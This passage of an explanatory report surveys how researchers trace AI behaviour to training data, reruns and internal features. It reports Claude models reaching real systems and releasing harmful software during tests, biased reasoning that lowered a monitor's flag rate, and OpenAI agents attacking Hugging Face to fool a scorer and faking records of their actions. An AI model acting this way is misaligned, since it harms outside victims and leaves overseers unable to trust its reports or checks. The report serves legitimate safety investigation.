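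Estimates that need less computation are much less reliable. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern for constructions like "There are few cars", but the figure for facts was at most 35%.

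Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. A model might learn to write "the boy hurt himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", and the researchers found that most of the top-ranked sentences without the full grammatical pattern were still relevant to it. Facts were harder to trace. Removing the sentences that linked the two names in a fact, and some that mentioned only one of them, reduced a model's accuracy on 601 well-documented facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%. If a model can still answer after the obvious sources are removed, a short list of documents can't fully explain where its answer came from.

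Attribution is even harder when many training documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. A widely used method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Adding documents that resembled the test question but were about something else brought the figure close to zero.

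The usual calculation was part of the problem. It averages over every token in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. It also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Once a model gives the crucial word a probability of 99%, this factor shrinks the word's gradient to a hundredth of its size. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of facts, they removed the factor from TRAK's scores, deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% when they used the original scores.

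Better scores would still not have been enough to solve the goblin case. If hundreds of examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing. The feedback loop causes another difficulty, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyses in general terms. The standard formula assumes that removing one example leaves all the others unchanged, but when a model helps to produce its own later training data, removing an early example also changes the data that come after it. Removing one early goblin could have altered what the model wrote next, and so what OpenAI later trained it on.

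### Looking for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in the output. OpenAI did this when it searched for "goblin" and "gremlin". *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for whole answers from the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds because its builders sorted the text in advance, like the index of a book.

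When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found training documents with the same words. A user can open them and check the claim. But the model might have written the sentence even if those documents had been left out of its training, and documents that word the fact differently might have influenced the output more. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the matches as causes of the output.

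Exact matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the code's true source first. Some influences on a model never appear as text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model picked up a preference for a particular animal from the scores another model gave its answers, even though a filter rejected nearly every answer containing the animal's name. The Nerdy reward also produced scores, so a search for "goblin" could find the answers it had encouraged, but OpenAI had to compare the scores to find the reward.

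### Whether learning itself is opaque

OpenAI chose the Nerdy reward and could inspect the answers it scored, yet nobody there foresaw the goblins. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that designers can have full access to the learning process and still not understand it, a problem it calls learning opacity. The term is broader than Søgaard's training opacity because it also covers failures to understand why training succeeds or fails and why it goes quickly or slowly. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

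One difficulty is that results can be sensitive to the starting point. For example, replacing a number x with 4 × x × (1 − x) ten times in a row gives about 0.53 if x starts at 0.51, but about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. In neural networks, the method for drawing the random initial weights matters most. Stein and Raidl cite an image-recognition experiment in which a network learned with one such method but failed to learn with another that differed in a single setting.

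Feedback between weights also makes it hard to trace a behaviour back to training. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts all the weights, and the change to each one depends on the current values of the others. Researchers have not found a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network will develop, so they have to run experiments and generalise from the results.

The last property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one study, a change to a single training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that even experts often cannot foresee the broad effects of their choices without training the network. They think some of the opacity may be impossible to remove, because these properties are part of how networks learn.

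The goblin case supports the part of this argument about foresight. A small bias in one reward visibly affected several models, and OpenAI discovered it only after users had seen the results. The other two properties explain less. The habit persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so it probably did not depend on one unlucky set of starting weights, though OpenAI did not test this. Stein and Raidl are concerned with feedback among the weights during training, but the feedback in this case ran from the model's answers to its later training data, and OpenAI could describe that loop in five short steps. The argument also covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer, while the goblins apparently began in reinforcement learning. Stein and Raidl suspect that a similar analysis would apply to other methods.

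The investigation also shows that builders can find where in training a behaviour came from without following the weights. OpenAI counted words, compared scores and searched examples. This fits Stein and Raidl's own suggestion that researchers might understand training better by describing it at a coarser level than single weights.

Their claim that some opacity is irreducible is harder to assess. They say damping the three properties would fundamentally change how these systems learn. But Ilyas and Engstrom report that developers can often make training smooth with fairly small changes, after which the effects of removing a little data become almost perfectly predictable. At least some of the sensitivity to data therefore seems to depend on engineering choices. However, these predictions can be calculated only after training has finished, so OpenAI could not have used them to foresee what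 the Nerdy reward would do.

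## Establishing why a model acted as it did in one episode

OpenAI's goblin investigation explained a habit that appeared in many answers. Later in 2026, Anthropic tried to explain particular episodes in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It published one explanation in July and a different one in September.

### The July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. That was false, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents in six runs. Each incident involved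 a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems, but carried on in all four of its runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, reasoned its way back to the view that it was not, and released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.
- An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

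Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models, the harness being the software that runs a test. Its evidence was mainly the chain of thought that each model wrote between actions. For most of each run, the models described the systems they met as part of the exercise, and Anthropic took these descriptions to reflect what the models believed. If they did, a false belief encouraged by the test's prompt explained the actions. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped without being told to.

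### How the explanation changed

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means a willingness to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, kept both. The company regretted its strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

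The September report also added a fourth incident, in which an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

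Much of the evidence against the July explanation was already in the July report, which quoted Mythos 5's remark that releasing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". By September, Anthropic had checked what the models wrote against other evidence. The new incident does not explain the change of mind, since Anthropic had examined it only briefly and was less concerned about it than about the others, largely because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task with a command that did not work.

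In one check, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly written this after only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since the copies had not seen the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. They also had to answer whether the systems were real, a question the original had often not addressed.

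The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in about 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but in only about 15% by its 250th action, even though signs that it was on the real internet had been accumulating. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% compared with 13%), which should not happen if its answers reflected a belief based only on the evidence.

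The written reasoning also made one of Anthropic's automated monitors less likely to flag Mythos 5's actions. When the company later tested this monitor, which looks for reckless behaviour in transcripts, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed.

Anthropic had already named both faults in August, while it was still running the experiments, so the experiments alone did not change its mind. The company still says it trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The September account therefore rests partly on a closer reading of the same kind of evidence as the July one.

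### Rerunning a model from the same point

Resampling is the most informative of the newer methods. Investigators cut a transcript off just before the action they want to explain, then let the model continue from there many times. Each run uses new random draws, so the continuations differ. The investigators count how many contain the action, then change one feature of the situation and repeat the process.

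Suppose an AI agent at a bank is completing a loan file, finds that the applicant's income is missing and makes up a figure. The file contains a note that it must be ready by five o'clock. The bank's engineers rerun the agent from just before it made up the figure, 1,000 times with the note and 1,000 times without it:

- With the note, the agent makes up a figure in 600 runs.
- Without the note, it makes up a figure in 400 runs.

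Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large, so the engineers can say that the note makes the agent more likely to invent a figure at this point in this file. With only ten reruns of each kind, a result of 6 against 4 would mean little. The agent does not need a deadline to invent a figure, since it did so 400 times without one. The engineers also cannot say that time pressure is responsible, because deleting the note also removed an instruction to finish the file. They could test this by keeping the instruction and moving the deadline to next month.

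The comparison is much less informative about the run that started the inquiry. At most 400 of the 600 bad runs would have gone wrong without the note, so the note made the difference in at least 200. It may have made the difference in all 600 if it also stopped the agent from inventing a figure in the 400 runs that did not go wrong. The probability that the note made the difference in the original run could therefore be anywhere from one third to 1. More reruns of the same kind would make the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range much.

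### What the reruns showed

Anthropic's reruns of the three main incidents gave these results:

| Model and behaviour | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 acts on the real company's system | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 acts on the real company's system | A record showing that the company is years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 acts on the real company's system | A notice forbidding access | 23% |
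| Opus 4.7 acts on the real company's system | A firmer ban in a message from the user | 0% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | Details that make the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning | 14% |
| Research model backs off within ten actions | A sentence in its reasoning saying the target is real | 100% |
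| Mythos 5 acts outside the test network | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 acts outside the test network | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, but not on whether the company was real. This fits what it wrote during the incident, when it called the company real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model seldom questioned that assumption. In reruns of key moments, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

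The reruns weaken the good news in the July report. The research model had stopped after recognising a real company, but it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Anthropic points out that it might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. But if its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

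Adding a neutral sentence as a control raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so an added sentence can change what the model does even when the sentence takes no side. This makes 14% a better baseline than 5.5% for measuring the effect of telling the model that its target was real, though the effect is very large from either baseline.

The results for Mythos 5 were the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted because it thought nothing was real, signs of reality should have made it less likely to act. When it saw these signs just as it was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted hardly changed.

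The model's beliefs still made some difference. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It responded to certainty, but a serious possibility of harming real people was not enough to stop it. Anthropic's word "reckless" describes this behaviour better than "mistake".

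The researchers also tested whether the model carried on partly because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

None of these rates fully explains the original run. In unchanged reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model went outside the test network less than half the time. The transcript therefore records one of two outcomes that were about equally likely, although the reruns lasted only five turns and the model might have returned to the plan later.

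The reruns also differ unavoidably from the incidents. Anthropic could not restore the internet to its earlier state, so in longer reruns another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. Each rerun also began with a record of everything the model had already done, which may have encouraged it to continue the same behaviour. AI graders decided whether the behaviour had recurred, and Anthropic puts more trust in the differences between conditions than in the recurrence rate for any one condition.

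Anthropic also used a tool that turns the models' activations into short written descriptions, which can include things that are not in the activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions contained a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Looking for the cause in training

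Anthropic found no single training origin for the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% of late episodes, so the rewards do not seem to have steadily strengthened the biased reasoning.

The company thought one possible cause was the lack of training exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits, for example by admitting that a task was impossible. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and it released the one without, partly because its staff found that version more usable. For a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from partway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of such exercises. In simulated tests, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

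OpenAI did not report a controlled training comparison like this one for the goblins. The comparison shows that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in tests. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour, but the experiment cannot show that including them would have prevented the incident.

### The apparent motive of OpenAI's agents

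The review that uncovered Anthropic's incidents began after OpenAI disclosed a larger one. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

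METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. Since most agents had several reasons, METR also had the AI pick a primary motive for each. The AI picked understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

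The agents' behaviour supports the finding. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. They had worked out the answers they were supposed to submit, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. For most of the two days before the attack, they worked mainly on ways around this check, which did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Their motive makes sense only given this false belief, which METR could identify because it knew how the scoring worked.

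About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had withdrawn, even from its own researchers, so METR could not test the motive by resampling that model. METR instead relied largely on what the agents wrote, as Anthropic had in July, although it could compare many agents and check what they wrote against what they did.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. METR also had to leave most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading.

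### What outsiders and developers can each check

Only someone with the model's weights and training history, usually the developer, can read its activations or retrain it with something changed. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened a behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

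An outsider rarely has information that a developer could not get, apart from records kept by the victims or by whoever ran the test. But an outsider can check the developer's choice of evidence without sharing its interest in the result. During its inquiry at OpenAI, METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to its sender. Many of the senders were missing from the roughly 285 transcripts METR had at that stage. OpenAI repeated the check, found that the set covered only about 30% of the activity, and supplied a much fuller one. The prospect of outside review also led Anthropic to find its fourth incident, while it was preparing transcripts for METR.

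This independence has limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In a separate inquiry into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

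In October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published separate analyses of an episode in AISI's tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) investigated the causes independently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have been able to tell they were in a test.

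Anthropic's September tests show that simulations cannot easily establish why a model acted as it did in a real incident. In a simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in the simulation but not in the original incidents.

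## Tracing the computation inside the network

Anthropic reran its models from the middle of their cybersecurity incidents and found changes to the transcript that made an action more or less likely. The reruns could not show the steps inside the network that led from the transcript to the action. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those steps. They record a network's activations, try to work out what the activations represent and how each affects the next, and then change some of them to test their explanation.

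Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field, gives the example of asking a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A model that answers "the euro" may have identified France as an intermediate step, or it may only have learned that texts about the Eiffel Tower often mention euros. Both models would give the same answer here, but they might give different answers about a less famous tower.

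### Building a graph for one prompt

Anthropic's March 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced a way to trace the steps of a network's computation. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which internal parts contributed to a particular output and by how much.

A language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. Most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the blocks' output. Training discouraged the transcoder from using many of its units at once, so each unit tends to respond to something narrower than a neuron does, such as mentions of France. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. They call a copy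 of the model with the transcoder in place of its neurons the "replacement model".

The researchers then simplify the calculation for the one prompt they want to explain. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the model's numbers. This makes the interactions between features linear, so the researchers can add up the features' contributions, as in the bank's hand-written credit rule.

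Software can now calculate the direct effect of each active feature and each word of the prompt on every later feature and on the score of each possible next token. For the Eiffel Tower question, suppose that "euro" has a score of 10, made up as follows:

- the "France" feature: 4
- the "currency" feature: 3
- the words of the prompt, acting directly: 1
- errors: 2

The graph also traces earlier steps in the computation. It might show, for instance, that the "France" feature was active mainly because of an earlier "Eiffel Tower" feature.

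The errors arise because the transcoder imitates the neurons imperfectly. The researchers add whatever it missed back into the calculation as "error nodes", so that the total matches the original model's. An error node can affect the output, but it has no label and the graph doesn't show what caused it, so a fifth of the score in this example is unexplained.

The last step is to test the graph on the original model. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for the method, lets researchers set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. If the "France" feature affects "euro" only directly, setting it to zero should cut the score from 10 to 6. If the score barely changes, either the graph is wrong or another part of the network has compensated. This test is essential because a substitute trained to produce the same outputs might produce them in a different way. For example, the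 small network with h1 and h2 and the one with k gave identical outputs until somebody interfered with them.

Using these graphs, Anthropic found that a model doesn't add numbers the way it says it does. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the technique. Discussing that work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because in both cases the mechanisms emerged without anyone programming them.

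The method often fails, though. Only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took. A researcher studying how models work in general can try another prompt after a failure, but a bank investigating an applicant's complaint has to explain the output that prompted it.

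Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph also can't explain why the model attended to one position from another, though it can show the information that moved between them. If a contract contains two dates and the model reports the wrong one, the mistake may lie in the attention step, which the graph doesn't explain. Knowledge Atlas adds that graphs are harder to interpret when a feature's role is to prevent an output. This may make it hard to find out why a chatbot failed to give a warning.

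### What the Jacobian lens reads

Anthropic's researchers took a less ambitious approach in 2026 with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given point in the model's processing, it lists words that the model is in a position to say, then or later, but it doesn't trace a whole calculation.

The lens works by estimating how small changes to an activation would affect the model's words. Suppose the activations at some layer consist of just two numbers, a and b. The researchers raise each one very slightly in three different texts and measure how fast the score for "France" rises:

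| Number raised | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The lens uses the averages, so its score for "France" is 2 × a + 0 × b. If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 8. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the idea of an enemy makes "France" more likely when a British person is discussing the Napoleonic Wars, but has no general connection with France. Here, b could represent "enemy", and Text 1 could be about Napoleon.

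The real calculation does this for all the numbers in a layer at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the lens, defines it with two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation:

J = average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(activations at this layer)

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × activations at this layer))

J is a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over effects on the current word and all later ones. W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the words by probability gives a ranked list for any layer and position in the text.

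The list can contain steps that never appear in the model's output. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven".

The researchers also changed the activations to test whether the model used what was on the list. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the model answered. They replaced the "Soccer" part of the activations with the "Rugby" part, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered that it had been thinking of rugby. In the Eiffel Tower case, replacing "France" with "China" made the model answer as if the tower were in China.

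The researchers also split the model's representation of various concepts into a part they could read with the lens and a part they couldn't. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. But when they replaced it with the readable part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A swap of the same size in the unreadable part did so in only 5%.

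*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, finds the evidence for these intermediate steps convincing and reports reproducing the core results on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. It also considers a rival explanation, that the model may combine a general representation of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city to get "Paris", rather than identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer directly, without showing that France was an earlier step. But in the layers of Claude where the intermediate step should be, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the final answer, which the rival explanation would not predict. In some of the Qwen prompts the reviewer examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the case for separate steps may be weaker there.

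The review distinguishes finding a model's variables (the quantities it stores) from finding its algorithm (how it calculates them). A complete causal trace would include both. The lens finds variables, so researchers can use it to show that "France" was present and that changing it changed the answer, but not how the network got from the tower to France or from France to the euro.

The lens also misses information that the model is using. In one test, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next, and supplied one. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens when the researchers asked what part of speech came next, but not when they asked for the next word. The model must have used grammatical information both times to get the answer right. An investigator who finds no mention of an applicant's nationality in the lens therefore cannot conclude that nationality played no part in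 the refusal.

The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, and in roughly the first third of the network its lists are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to particular positions in the texts used for the averages. Their version sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and largely discards the groups that produce poor lists. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

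Averaging over many texts causes a problem that better data cannot fix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the lens's words describe what an activation disposes the model to say across contexts, not what it leads to in one context. In the toy example, b raised the score for "France" by 3 per unit in Text 1, as much as a did, but the lens gave b no weight. Using the lens to explain the output in Text 1 would therefore leave out more than half of what pushed the model towards "France".

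According to the review, the lens will probably produce many false positives and be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Investigators can test those hypotheses by other means, such as reruns.

### Whether networks are "already clean"

Anthropic's researchers replaced neurons with trained features because they believed that most individual neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rests on a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire and earlier helped pioneer the study of neurons at OpenAI, writes that the old evidence had once convinced him too.

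The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely interfere with each other. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the network with more recent improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

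Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find its responses arbitrary, even though each step in its development is reasonable.

His figures for language models are for the two "poles" of each neuron, since neurons in many current models can have negative as well as positive activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

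The two projects counted different things in different models with different tools, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise is due to better tools. Cammarata also warns against taking the 90% too precisely, because it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool had attributed some "unrelated jobs" to the neuron, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

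The essay attracted both praise and strong criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three of the critical replies:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, which did not make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
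- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still do not know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other. Cammarata counted how many parts have an identifiable job, while Hilton judged how much people understand about how the model works. Such understanding has no agreed unit, so 0.01% is best read as "almost none". Both could be right if knowing what each part does explains very little about what the parts do together.

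### From labelled neurons to an output

Potts called the essay a hunch in October, but Goodfire published more systematic evidence the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested how well other models could use the descriptions. Given only a description, a model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Text that AI wrote from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

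These are real predictions, so the descriptions are more than plausible stories. But the 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which may be fairly easy because a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on a random passage. Telling Colorado from Wyoming would be a harder test.

Another experiment comes closer to explaining an output. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activations with ones that another model had simulated from the neuron's description. When neurons fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. A description therefore captures most of what a neuron contributes when it fires strongly.

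An output depends on many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied at each step and make the model's average error only 2.9% worse. This suggests that people who want to explain an output can ignore most of the network. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how far the result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

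| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect label, a person reading one label a second would need more than three days to cover the neurons involved in producing a single token. The person would still have to work out how those neurons had affected one another. Top commercial models are probably much larger.

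Some of the apparent cleanness may also come from the design of the model Goodfire tested. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons. If a group receives only certain kinds of text, its neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may differ, since its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

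However, as inneratom-ai acknowledges, the research organisation Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task, so a small one may explain a particular behaviour without anyone having to read 286,000 labels. All 286,000 neurons are needed to predict text in general almost as well as before, but a narrow question about one output could involve far fewer.

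A feature's label can be correct and still mislead people about what the feature does. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic studied cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, although the obvious guess was that it would make the model safer. The features had apparently been helping the model recognise risky actions and avoid them. Researchers could discover this only by changing the features, because the labels described what each feature represented but not whether it pushed the model towards the action or away from it.

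Labelled neurons can still be useful without a full reconstruction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. But a detector can find harmful text without explaining why harmful behaviours occur or anticipating them in models not yet built. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the field was originally supposed to provide such explanations and perhaps such predictions.

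### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

Researchers can also disagree about how a network works even when it is small enough to study completely. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small network had learned to do this on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number as an angle and combined the angles by means of a formula from school trigonometry:

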